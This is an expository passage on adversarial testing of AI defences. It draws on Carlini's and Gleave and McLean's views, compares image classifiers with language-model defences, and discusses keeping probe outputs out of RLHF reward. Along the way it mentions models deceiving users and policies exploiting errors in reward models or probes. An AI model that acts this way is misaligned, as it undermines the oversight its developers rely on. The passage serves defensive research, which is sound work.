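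Suppose a developer thinks a defence has an even chance of being sound. If four in five flawed defences would also pass the developer's own test, passing it raises that chance only to 56%. If an outside expert who breaks nine in ten flawed defences then fails to break this one, the chance rises to 93%. Ten more runs of the developer's weaker test would have added almost nothing. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the attacker's strength matters more than the number of tests passed.

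A fair sample of ordinary cases is enough to check the other premises, but evidence for a loaded premise has to come from someone who knows how the defence works and is trying to make the premise fail. Carlini recommends thinking about adversaries even when nobody expects an attack, because an adversary's best effort estimates the true worst case. If a determined person can't make a model deceive its user, it won't happen by chance either. This inference holds only if the person is good at such attacks, as Carlini's own example shows.

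Carlini grants that defending image classifiers may have been too hard a problem. The attacker in those studies has complete access to the classifier and can change any pixel, whereas a policy in RLHF normally has no access to its reward model's internals and starts from sensible text. An attacker can also change text in fewer ways than images, which might make language models easier to defend. But Carlini expects their defences to be harder to test. Nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, and the usual method of attack needs inputs that can change smoothly, which words can't. He says he can find out within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, and doubts that anyone could do the same for a language model.

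Gleave and McLean were similarly pessimistic in 2023. As far as they knew, no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had withstood a well-resourced attack. One of the best defences with a mathematical guarantee kept 77.8% accuracy on a standard set of photographs when an attacker could make only extremely small changes to them, compared with 91.0% for the best classifier on unaltered photographs. With slightly larger changes, still invisible to people, the guaranteed accuracy was only 54.6%. Their subjective estimates were a 20% chance that someone makes machine learning systems practically safe from catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does.

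Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require a solution to adversarial examples. One way to follow this advice is to exclude a probe's output from the reward, because the probe then doesn't need to be robust to a policy optimized to exploit its errors.
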